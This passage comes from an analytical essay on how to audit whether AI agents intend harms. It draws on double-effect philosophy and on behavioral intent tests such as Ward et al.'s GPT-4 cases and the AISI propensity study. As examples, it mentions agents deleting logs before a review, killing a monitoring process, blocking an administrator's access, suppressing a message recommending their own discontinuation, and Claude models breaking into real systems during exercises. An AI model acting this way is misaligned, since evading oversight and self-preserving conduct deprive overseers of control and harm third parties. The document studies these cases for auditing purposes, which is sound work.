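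## Deciding whether the harm and its trigger are one variable or two

In Thomson's loop case, whether the bystander intends the man's death depends on whether the model treats the trolley hitting the man and his death as one variable or two. Many findings that an agent used someone as a means depend on a similar choice. Some harms seem too closely tied to an agent's aim to count as side effects, but it is hard to say which ones. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

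### The potholers and the bomber

Foot raised the problem in the same paper as the runaway tram. A party of potholers lets a fat man lead the way out of a cave, and he gets stuck in the entrance, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it and then say they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", or only to blast him out of the cave. Foot thought the excuse ridiculous and expected supporters of double effect to reject it, but she thought they would have trouble explaining where to draw the line. She asked what the criterion of "closeness" could be, and left the question open.

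Philippa Foot was replying to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who discussed a woman in labor who will die unless a surgeon crushes the child's skull. Hart argued that the child's death is not strictly a means to saving her. Foot accepted that this follows from the usual wording of the doctrine of double effect, but said it would make nonsense of the doctrine. Even if the crushing and the death are two events, she thought they were much too close to treat one as intended and the other as a side effect.

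Jonathan Bennett's version of the excuse is harder to dismiss. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes his example of a bomber who attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale. The bomber says he needs the civilians only to seem dead for long enough to have that effect, and he would be quite happy if they survived.

That last remark proves less than it seems to, because it is true of any means. A burglar who drills into a safe would be just as happy to get the money without drilling, but he still intends to drill. Whether the bomber intends the deaths depends on how the equations connect them to the appearance of death. Let H be 1 if the bombs hit the civilians, D be 1 if they die, and S be 1 if they seem dead, which is enough to break morale. Suppose the bomber's utility rises by 10 if morale breaks, falls by 2 if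 the civilians die, and falls by 1 if he flies the raid. The raid then gives him a utility of 7, and staying at home gives him 0. In both models below, D = H.

| Held fixed | Utility of staying at home if they seem dead because they are dead (S = D) | Utility of staying at home if the bombs cause each effect separately (S = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The bombs hit them | 8 | 8 |
| They die | 8 | −2 |
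| They seem dead | 10 | 10 |

An outcome is sufficient by itself if the number is at least 7. The bomber intends the deaths in the first model, even if he would be glad of survivors, but not in the second. Part of the dispute is factual, because the first model is correct if survivors would have been walking about the next day in full view of the enemy.

### Splitting and merging without limit

The bomber can still reply by splitting the civilians' deaths into two variables, one for their being lifeless during the war and one for their being lifeless afterwards. He needs only the first, because only the first affects morale, and the permanent part of death then becomes a side effect. An AI agent that deletes its logs before a review could offer the same excuse, since it needs the logs to be missing only until the review ends.

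We can split almost any harm into the part that helps the agent and the rest, which then no longer leads to the goal. Someone who pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people can say that only the collision was needed. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, agrees that the man's injuries and death do nothing to save the five, and says that harm itself is almost never the means in the cases to which people apply double effect.

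Splitting also erases the contrast between Thomson's two cases. On the diverging tracks, the trolley's turn saves the five and kills the one. In the finer loop model, the trolley's hitting the man saves the five and kills him. If X stands for the turn in one case and the hit in the other, both cases have the equations

five live = X

man dies = X.

If the two cases also have the same utilities, a test that uses only these equations must give both the same verdict. The problem of isomorphism therefore arises for intention as well as for causation.

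Merging variables too freely is just as bad, because an auditor could then turn any harm that is certain to accompany an intended step into a means. If we use one variable on the diverging tracks for "the trolley turns and the man dies", pulling the lever still gives −1.1. With the merged variable held fixed, not pulling gives −1, because the five live and one man dies. Since not pulling is then better, the bystander intends the merged event, which includes the man's death.

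### Looking for a criterion of closeness

One proposal, drawing on work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that a single act can have several descriptions. Once the surgeon has crushed the child's skull, nobody has to do anything more to kill the child, so crushing the skull and killing the child are the same act, and it would be odd to say the surgeon intended one and not the other. But the bystander who throws the switch doesn't have to do anything more to kill the man on the side track either. By this reasoning, as Fitzpatrick explains, throwing the switch is killing him, and the standard example of a side effect becomes an intended killing.

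William FitzPatrick compares states of affairs instead of acts. He argues that an agent cannot intend one state and only foresee another if the agent knows that the natural relation between them is constitutive and not merely causal. Given what trolleys do to people, a man's being in a trolley's path in such a way as to stop it constitutes his being hurt. Throwing a switch, by contrast, only causes harm later. In a causal model, this amounts to putting constitutively related states in one variable, with no arrow between them.

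The proposal gives the usual verdicts on both cases, but it needs a way to tell constitution from causation, and the answer depends partly on which facts we hold fixed. If the man on the side track cannot get off it, an opponent could say that the trolley's running along that stretch of track and its hitting him are the same event. Fitzpatrick, who is interested in how people actually think, accepts that the criteria for telling the two relations apart would have to be complex.

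Some philosophers reject closeness altogether. Alison Hills gives the example of a bomber who intends to destroy a ball-bearing factory but not the largest factory in the city, even though they are the same factory. If intentions can differ even when the events are identical, then intending one event does not imply intending another, however close the two are. A causal model with one variable for the factory cannot represent this difference.

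On Lawrence Masek's "strict" account, which considers only the agent's own beliefs and aims, an agent intends an effect if it is the agent's end, or if the agent believes it belongs to the causal sequence that leads to the end. Masek places the footbridge victim's harm in that sequence. But if the hit and the death are separate variables, the death is on a side branch that does not lead to the end, and by Masek's definition the pusher does not intend it. The variables therefore have to be chosen before the account can be applied.

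### Asking about the victim instead of the harm

Warren Quinn largely accepted that the bomber may not intend any harm, but argued that this doesn't matter. The more objectionable kind of conduct, which he called direct agency, is deliberately involving people in something that harms them and that furthers one's purpose through their involvement. The bomber involves civilians in a bombing, knowing that bombs kill, so in Quinn's view it makes no difference whether he wanted them dead or only apparently dead.

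A causal model can represent this idea with a variable P for whether the man is present. On the loop, the trolley hits something only if the bystander pulls the lever and the man is there, so the survival of the five depends on P. On the diverging tracks, only the man's death depends on P. Adding P therefore gives the two cases different equations without merging the hit and the death into one variable.

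The test needs care in the potholers' case because the others could walk out if the fat man vanished, so their escape does not depend on his presence. He is an obstacle, whereas the man on the loop is a tool. An auditor can cover both cases by asking whether the agent would still have acted if it had known that the victim was not there. The bystander at the diverging tracks would still pull the lever, but the bystander at the loop would not, and the potholers would not use the dynamite. The question needs to cover obstacles because AI agents often disable them. For example, an agent that kills a monitoring process would have had no reason to act if nothing had been monitoring it.

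The answer still depends partly on the details of the case. Suppose the civilians had secretly left the city and the enemy, seeing only ruins, would have believed them dead. The bomber's plan would then work just as well without them, and he could say that he needed only to hit their houses.

Quinn's version of double effect also covers more conduct than the traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others. Supporters of double effect often say that he only foresees his death, but he certainly involves himself in something harmful for a purpose. If that is permissible, the explanation can't be that the harm was indirect. Quinn can allow such cases because he held only that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does. An auditor who uses his test should report that the agent harmfully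 involved someone, which is a weaker finding than intent to harm.

### Leaving the agent's mind out of it

Nye goes further and removes intention from the doctrine. In Nye's version, an act's benefits count for less, or not at all, if they come at someone else's expense, whatever the agent intended. One argument for this is that we can choose what to do but not what to intend. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends at midnight to drink an unpleasant toxin the next morning. We cannot form that intention just to get the money.

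Nye accepts this argument but thinks the main fault of the usual doctrine is that it puts the purity of our own hearts above other people's welfare. Suppose Alastair is about to push the large man in front of the trolley, and you could shout a warning. It seems wrong to stay silent so that the five will live. Nye says it would make no moral difference if a humanoid robot or a giant Roomba were doing the pushing, because the five would still be saved at the man's expense.

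Nye takes two ways of making "at someone's expense" precise from Quinn's work. One is the idea of harmfully using a person. The other asks whether the act saves some people by ensuring that an event occurs which harms others. The second seems to condemn the bystander at the diverging tracks, because the trolley's turn saves the five and kills the one. We could avoid that by splitting the turn into "leaves the main track" and "enters the side track", but then the choice of variables is deciding the verdict again. (Nye is skeptical of the common intuition that such collateral harm is permissible, so the condemnation may be welcome.)

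An auditor could apply an objective test without evidence about the agent's beliefs, but would learn less about what the agent will do next. An agent may succeed at someone's expense without knowing it, and such an agent has no reason to try again if the harm doesn't occur.

In *The Closeness Problem*, a chapter of *Intention and Wrongdoing*, Stuchlik (2021) argues that philosophers have exaggerated the problem and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. Stuchlik accepts that criteria tend to be arbitrary or open to counterexamples. If double effect can do without one, an auditor could leave the variables finely split and accept that some agents who do terrible things did not intend the harm. The auditor would then need another explanation of why the act was wrong, as in the case of Foot's oil merchants.

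### Which version fits people's judgments?

Fitzpatrick compares the proposals as theories of how ordinary people judge, and tentatively favors Quinn's. Some of the evidence comes from a 2007 study by Waldmann and Dieterich, in which an agent can divert a trolley from a bus with ten people inside toward a bus with two. In one version the side track loops back, so the second bus has to stop the trolley to save the ten. Participants generally approved of diverting it in both versions, with no significant difference between the two.

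Waldmann and Dieterich took this as evidence against double effect. But an empty bus would presumably have stopped the trolley just as well, so in Quinn's terms the two passengers were not necessary. Fitzpatrick argues that the result counts against FitzPatrick and Masek, because the passengers' deaths are tied to the collision and lie on the path to the rescue. For Masek, at least, that depends on how the model defines its variables. If "the trolley hits the bus" and "the passengers die" are separate variables, the deaths are off the path to the rescue, and his account also predicts approval.

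Other results conflict:

- John Mikhail compared a loop on which a man's body slows the train with one on which a heavy object behind him does. Participants were significantly less likely to permit diverting the train when it needed the man. Hauser and colleagues found much the same in 2007.
- Greene and colleagues found no significant difference in 2009. They suspected that Mikhail's wording, which called the man a "heavy object" in only one version, had affected the answers.
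- Liao and colleagues stated explicitly in 2012 that the five would die unless the trolley hit the man. Participants still tended to permit diverting it, even when they saw this case first.
- Waldmann and Wiegmann described a passenger whom a collision would throw against a train's brake lever, stopping the train and killing him. Participants rated causing the collision highly, although the rescue needed him.

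The last two results are hard to explain with Quinn's version. Waldmann and his colleagues instead explain their findings by proposing that people object more to acting on a victim, as on the footbridge, than to redirecting a threat. Fitzpatrick concludes that the evidence does not yet decide between this theory and Quinn's. The evidence also weakens the earlier finding about the loop that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on.

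Participants in these experiments were asked what the agent may or should do, not what it intended. Their answers can help an auditor predict how the public will react to a verdict, but they cannot show which variables are correct.

### Rothfus's common decision rule

Philosophers often use trolley problems to argue that consequentialism, which judges acts purely by their outcomes, neglects the causal structure of a decision. *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (Rothfus, 2025) represents these problems as suitably extended structural causal models. Consequentialist theories and theories inspired by double effect can then be compared as applying the same decision rule to different inputs.

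An invented rule, much simpler than a full theory, illustrates the idea. We give each death a weight and choose the act with the lowest weighted total. A consequentialist gives every death a weight of 1. A supporter of double effect gives a death a weight of 6 if the agent intends it as a means, and otherwise 1. A follower of Quinn gives it a weight of 6 if it results from using the victim. Not pulling the lever always scores 5, and pulling it scores as follows:

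| Theory | Diverging tracks | Loop, hit and death merged | Loop, hit and death separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double effect, intended deaths | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Double effect, harmful use | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Only the middle row changes when we split the variable. The consequentialist pulls the lever in every case, and the follower of Quinn refuses on the loop under either model. With ten people on the main track, a weight of 6 would no longer be enough to forbid pulling, which fits Quinn's view that a larger benefit can justify direct agency. Nye's version would instead reduce the value of the lives saved.

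An auditor can use this approach to distinguish ethical disagreements from disagreements about the model. If people dispute the weight, their disagreement is ethical, and an audit can report the result for several weights. Changing the weights will not settle a dispute over whether the hit and the death are separate variables, because that is a disagreement about the model.

### Rules for drawing the variables

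Three rules could help an auditor decide:

- Logical rule: merge two events if one logically requires the other, as in the earlier ban on logically related variables.
- Intervention rule: split them if something could change one and leave the other as it was.
- Representation rule: split them if the agent can represent one without the other. This extends the remark by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about someone who can't imagine a hit that doesn't kill.

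Applied to the potholers and the bomber, they give these results:

| Rule | "Blown to pieces" and "dies" | "Seem dead" and "are dead" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Two variables | Two variables |
| Intervention | One variable | Two variables |
| Representation | One, for anyone who can't imagine surviving it | Two variables |

The rules disagree about the potholers because it is logically possible, but biologically impossible, for a man to be in pieces and alive. All three rules treat the civilians' seeming dead and being dead as two variables in the bomber's case, since people can seem dead without being dead and his excuse shows that he knows this. But if the civilians seem dead only because they are dead, their deaths are still a means, as in the first model, so separating the variables doesn't clear him. FitzPatrick's criterion would also count against him, because being hit by bombs arguably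 constitutes being harmed.

The number of variables can also depend on how the potholers describe their aim. If they say that they wanted only to blast the man out of the cave, the intervention rule seems to allow separate variables for blasting him out and for his death, because he might have survived in strong enough armor, though there was none in the cave. An auditor who treats two events as separate variables should therefore name the intervention that would separate them, and say whether it was available at the time or requires changing facts that the model treats as fixed.

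The representation rule suits the intent test best because that test uses the agent's subjective model. However, the rule gives the most excuses to the most sophisticated agents, since an agent that can distinguish a hundred stages between a command and a harm can claim that its intention stopped at any of them. At the other extreme, an agent with no representation of the harm cannot intend it at all.

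The logical rule works best as a minimum requirement for every model. If the other two rules disagree, the auditor can run the test on both models and report whether the verdict changes. The auditor should choose the model before reaching a verdict, because moral disapproval can affect how we describe an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People who would say that this person intended the death, but that someone who diverted the trolley to save five people did not, are letting their disapproval decide what was intended.

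We can also test an excuse by looking at what else the agent could have done. If the agent that needed its logs to be missing for an hour erased them permanently, when it could just as easily have moved them to another folder and put them back, the claim that it cared only about that hour is harder to believe. It may still have been indifferent to the permanent loss.

### Oblique intent

Whether the harm and its trigger are one variable or two matters less under oblique intent, which covers virtually certain side effects as well as means. The American Model Penal Code has a similar category, acting "knowingly", which it ranks just below acting "purposely".

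Ashton's formal test compares the agent's own probability of the side effect, given either the act alone or the success of the agent's aim, with a chosen threshold C. The side effect must concern different variables from the intended outcome. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton considers a bomber who buys a fake bomb from undercover police. The bomb cannot explode, but the bomber believes it can, so the verdict is the same as for a working bomb.

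In the loop trolley case, the bystander directly intends the man's death in the merged model and obliquely intends it in the finer one. Where the law treats direct and oblique intent alike, the auditor doesn't have to choose between the models. The same is true for the potholers who blow a man to pieces and the bomber who only needs people to seem dead. If the harm is likely enough given the act alone, the auditor only has to establish that the agent had some separate aim, without identifying it.

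Under a separate rule, Ashton counts necessary steps as directly intended, and cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his reason. But this rule still depends on whether the hit and the death are separate variables, because we have to decide which of them was the necessary step.

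Oblique intent covers far too much. The bystander at the diverging tracks also obliquely intends the man's death, a patient who has a tooth pulled obliquely intends the pain, and Ashton's plane bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. A surgeon whose lifesaving operation is certain to injure the patient needs protection from some other part of the law, and Ashton suggests the defense of necessity or the doctrine of double effect. If the defense is double effect, the court still has to ask whether the harm was a means, so it faces the closeness problem at a later stage.

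The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed a narrower exception, under which people do not obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid that result. In one example, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. The exception protects him if the result is defined as serious harm to the child. Its protection is less clear if harm from the fire and harm from the fall are separate variables, because he was trying to prevent burns, not broken bones.

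Whether the threshold is met also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose an agent sends risky instructions to 1,000 users, and each user independently has a 0.5% chance of serious harm. With C at 0.99, the agent does not obliquely intend serious harm to any particular user. But the chance that at least one user is seriously harmed is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, so the agent does obliquely intend serious harm to at least one user. An auditor who charges an agent with oblique intent has to specify which outcome the charge concerns.

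## Finding out which variables the agent acts on

The counterfactual intent test uses the agent's own causal model, so an auditor has to find out what that model contains. In Chisholm's example, a driver on his way to murder his uncle runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. Ward and colleagues call the driver Louis and draw two models of the case. The model of what really happened has one variable for both the uncle's death and the pedestrian's. Louis's own model has separate variables for his uncle's death, which he wants, and the pedestrian's death, from which he gains nothing.

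The test would find an intention to kill in the first model but not in the second. A court can learn what Louis believed by questioning him and the people he talked to. An auditor can question an AI agent too, but its answers may not match the variables it acted on, and nobody can look those up in its code.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching what changes

Ward and colleagues therefore add a definition of intent that uses only behavior. Under their subjective definition, intent depends on whether another policy would be at least as good for the agent if certain outcomes were guaranteed, while under the behavioral one it depends on whether the agent actually changes its policy when we guarantee them.

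Let Γ(M) be the policy that the agent adopts in the environment M. Let M_Y be the same environment after an intervention that holds the outcomes in the set Y at the values the agent's policy would have given them, possibly only in some contexts. The agent behaviorally intends an outcome O if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_Y)

for some Y that includes O, and no smaller choice of outcomes or contexts would have changed the policy. The auditor doesn't need to know any utilities.

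Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the subjective one under two conditions:

- Robust optimality: whatever intervention we make, the agent adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility.
- Ties: the agent keeps its policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The proof relies on the fact that holding outcomes at the values the current policy already produces does not change that policy's value. An optimal agent will therefore switch only if some other policy has become at least as good, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if another policy becomes strictly better, an optimal agent has to switch. If the two are equally good, it might not, so the proof needs the condition on ties.

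Ties are common in practice. When we held viewing time fixed for the recommender system, the addictive and dull policies both had an expected utility of 1.7. A system that kept showing addictive videos out of habit would then look as if viewing time had never influenced its choice.

The test also assumes that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment. Robust optimality supports this assumption, because an agent that does well under every intervention must have learned roughly how its environment works. The theorem therefore doesn't cover people like Louis. If he had acted optimally in the real world, he would have recognized his uncle and steered toward him on purpose. Many audits will concern agents that were similarly mistaken about something important.

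At the other extreme, the behavioral definition applies to very simple systems. A thermostat turns the heating off if we warm the room some other way, so under this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that we can better model as maximizing a utility. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* defends attributing intent to agents that learn by trial and error and then look up an action for each situation, with no planning and no model of the world. People also act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. The paper grants that explaining such an agent's intent still requires a model. The auditor then has to supply that model's variables.

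### Coins, ambulances and bananas

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the behavioral test to systems that are now old. The first was an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When other researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin had not changed the agent's policy, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going to the end. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped going to the end once it had the coin, so it did intend to get the coin.

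While the coin stayed at the right end, "gets the coin" and "reaches the end" always happened together, so a model with one variable for both would have predicted the first agent's behavior perfectly. Moving the coin showed which of the two the agent was acting on.

The other demonstrations used OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

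They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. It therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said the word and then went back to hinting at bananas, so getting the user to say "monkey" was a means of getting them to say "banana".

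These are illustrations rather than experiments. Ward and colleagues counted any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy, and they note that replies can depend on small details of the prompt. A language model can also give different replies to the same prompt, so an auditor would need many replies to each version of the prompt.

### A translation with two readings

In another case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English. The text contained instructions for making something dangerous, and GPT-4 translated it. Ward and colleagues then tried to guarantee the outcome by having the user name the thing and say they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 refused to translate the text.

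Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to give the user the dangerous knowledge, because GPT-4 changed its behavior when we guaranteed that the user had that knowledge. This is hard to believe of a model trained to be harmless, and Ward and colleagues offer two other interpretations.

On one reading, GPT-4 was like Louis. It had a variable for whether the user got a translation but had not connected the text with anything dangerous. The added sentence made that connection, so GPT-4 used a different causal model when it refused than when it translated. On this reading, it did not intentionally give the user dangerous knowledge.

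On the other reading, GPT-4 understood the text from the start but first put more weight on being helpful. The added sentence, in which the user named the dangerous thing, led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. If so, Ward and colleagues say, GPT-4 may have instructed the user intentionally.

For that last step, the auditor has to establish both whether GPT-4 had a variable for the danger and how that variable was connected to its goal. Suppose translating is worth 5 to GPT-4 and the user's dangerous knowledge is worth −2, so translating gives 3 and refusing gives 0. If the user had the knowledge either way, refusing would give −2 and GPT-4 would still translate. The knowledge is therefore a side effect that GPT-4 foresaw and accepted. It would be a means only if GPT-4 saw the user's knowledge as part of being helpful.

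The numbers also show that GPT-4's refusal was not an ordinary response to a guarantee. Translating does no further harm if the user already has the knowledge, so an agent that disliked only the harm should have been more willing to translate, however much weight it gave to the harm. The added sentence must have done something besides fixing the outcome, unless GPT-4 wanted the user to have the knowledge.

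A control could separate these effects. The auditor could have the user name the dangerous thing but say that they do *not* know how to make it:

| What the user adds | If GPT-4 wanted the user to know | If naming the danger changed its model or priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Translates | Translates |
| Names it and already knows how to make it | Has no reason to translate | Refuses |
| Names it and does not know how to make it | Translates | Refuses |

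Only the last row distinguishes the two explanations, but it would not show whether the sentence changed GPT-4's model or its priorities. To investigate this, the auditor could ask a fresh copy of GPT-4 what the text is about. If the copy could not tell, GPT-4 probably had not recognized the danger, but a correct answer would not prove that GPT-4 had recognized it while translating.

### Larger tests on newer models

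*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) reports a much larger study, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each of the 11 test environments gave the model an opportunity to do something its users would disapprove of. For example, an assistant that filtered a CEO's messages could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the environments independently and estimated how much each changed the odds of misbehavior.

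One feature, "action efficacy" (whether the misbehavior would achieve its apparent purpose), comes close to the behavioral test. Ward and colleagues guarantee the outcome, whereas here the researchers make the act futile. In both cases the act makes no difference to the outcome, so an agent that cares only about the outcome has no reason to act.

Efficacy had only small effects. Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and what the humans wanted, mattered much more. When either of these had a clear effect, it increased misbehavior 92% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effects of efficacy as some evidence that the models were responding to prominent features of the story rather than to the consequences of their acts. However, they do not know whether the models formed the intended beliefs about efficacy. The efficacy cues were also subtler than those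 for goal conflict, which often took up several paragraphs.

One of their findings depended on how they had defined misbehavior. In an environment about buying computer chips, misbehavior meant failing to send an urgent email that the user had requested. The newest Claude models almost never did this unless there was a goal conflict. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. A variable with only the values "sent" and "not sent" doesn't distinguish a cautious question from sabotage.

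Suppose researchers tune a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. Some of the drop would have followed almost any change, because they tuned the rest of the scenario to the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning their environments on random combinations of features. An auditor faces a similar problem because people investigate incidents in which something went wrong. Before concluding that a guaranteed outcome changed the agent's behavior, the auditor should replay the incident many times with nothing changed.

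### Does the agent have one true goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such test can measure an agent's goals objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's formal model.

Their main target is a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts an agent as directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that keeps moving toward some cheese in a maze scores highly. But its goal could be to eat this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and to eat it now or just secure it for later. In general, we have to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. This is the closeness problem again, since a bomber who needs civilians to seem dead and one who needs them to both seem and be dead have goals that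 differ by one condition.

Looking inside the agent brings other difficulties. Different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on facts outside the agent. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because the tasks were arbitrary ways of sorting artificial data points, and a classifier may fail to detect information that the weights contain. We can also infer little from it about methods that examine a network's activity while it works on a task.

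The problem of added conditions is more serious, but an auditor can often tolerate it. We can test whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow by offering it a yellow block. There will always be finer descriptions that we haven't tested, but an audit only needs to distinguish between those that would change the verdict. If an agent blocked an administrator's access to a server, it matters whether the agent wanted to avoid oversight or to protect a running job, but probably not whether it wanted to protect the job until noon or until one o'clock.

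Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings. They would rather observe how agents behave over time in realistic simulations with other agents, since most formal measures treat an agent as if it acted alone. They admit that simulations will be useful only if they resemble the situations agents actually face.

### Reading the agent's own map

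*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behavior and the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids toward a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model could always see the whole grid.

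Some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Removing the door guarantees that the way is open, so an agent that wanted the key only as a means should then ignore it. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The agent mostly treated the key as a means, but it was also drawn to the key when the key had no use. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

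They then trained a second, much smaller network to predict the contents of each square from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. This produced maps of the grid as the agent seemed to represent it. The maps got roughly 70% of squares right. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were vague about walls.

The researchers used these decoded maps to check whether a wrong move would have been right if the grid had looked the way the agent represented it. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in fairly open grids. An auditor who used only the real grid might take these moves as evidence that the agent was not trying to reach the goal, when it may have been mistaken about where things were. Chance would explain some of the matches, since there are only four possible moves.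 The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did in nearly every condition, so the maps are at best an imprecise version of what the agent used.

It is also unclear whether the agent acts on the information in these maps, because information that we can read from a network may have no effect on what the network does. To check, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the kind of position from which they had read the maps did not affect the agent's choices. The choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the positions that described the grid or came just before the move. An auditor who finds "this is a real company" in an agent's internal activity should therefore check whether changing that activity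 changes what the agent does.

### Measuring progress toward a set of states

Another approach does not try to find the agent's variables at all. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops a measure from an earlier joint paper, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). The auditor chooses a set of states, such as all those in which a car has hit a pedestrian, and calculates three probabilities of reaching it. P is the probability under the agent's policy, and Pmax and Pmin are the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy allowed in the comparison. Then

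agency = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin).

Agency measures how much difference the agent could make, and the intention quotient measures how much of that power it used to reach the set. If P is 0.7, Pmax is 0.9 and Pmin is 0.1, agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. For a sequence of states, the auditor averages the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent had more agency.

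In the main example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. Cano Córdoba requires an agency of at least 0.5, and then counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The car had a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, because little that it did could have made a difference. The method then generates similar scenarios, for instance with a drier road or no truck, until there is enough evidence. It gave these results for three drivers:

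| Driver | Scenarios examined | Agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian when it can | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intent |

The verdicts fit the way Cano Córdoba had designed the drivers, though the thresholds were arbitrary and nobody compared the results with human judgments.

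The auditor still has to choose the set of states, and the verdict depends on that choice. In the diverging-tracks case, the bystander pulls the lever. For the set of states in which the man on the side track dies, P and Pmax are 1 and Pmin is 0, so the quotient is 1 and the bystander seems fully intent on killing him. For the set in which *somebody* dies, all three probabilities are 1, so agency is 0 and there is no evidence of intent. The measure also assigns the same quotient to the man's death and the rescue of the five, so it cannot distinguish a side effect from a goal.

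The result also depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose P is 0.5, Pmax is 0.9 and Pmin, the chance of a collision for the most careful normal driver, is 0.4. The quotient is 0.2. If we also allow a car that never moves, Pmin falls to 0 and the quotient rises to 0.56, although the behaviour of the driver under investigation hasn't changed. For this reason, Cano Córdoba excludes cars that stop when no pedestrian is near.

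The measure also doesn't account for the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and so drives at 80 km/h in 30 km/h zones. If the set contains the states in which the car exceeds the limit, the car shows evidence of intentional speeding. But the car is obeying the signs as its own variables represent them. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users the fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. That may be enough to hold the manufacturer responsible, but the two cases need different repairs, because fixing the camera would slow down a car that misreads signs but not one that intends to speed.

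### When the agent doubts what it is told

With a language model, an auditor usually guarantees an outcome by telling the model that it will happen, but the model may not believe this. Suppose an agent values an outcome at 10 and the act that brings it about at −1, so acting gives a total of 9. The auditor tells the agent that the outcome will happen anyway, and the agent believes this with probability *q*. Not acting then has an expected value of 10*q*, so the agent will stop only if *q* is at least 0.9. If it is 80% sure, it will still act, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that it did not intend the outcome. This is the opposite of the error in the translation case, where the added sentence could have led to a false finding of intent.

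The same problem arises when the auditor changes other facts. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to Claude treating the real systems as part of the exercise.

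In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed, because its only evidence was Claude's own statements. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents with edited evidence and found that different models seemed to act on different variables.

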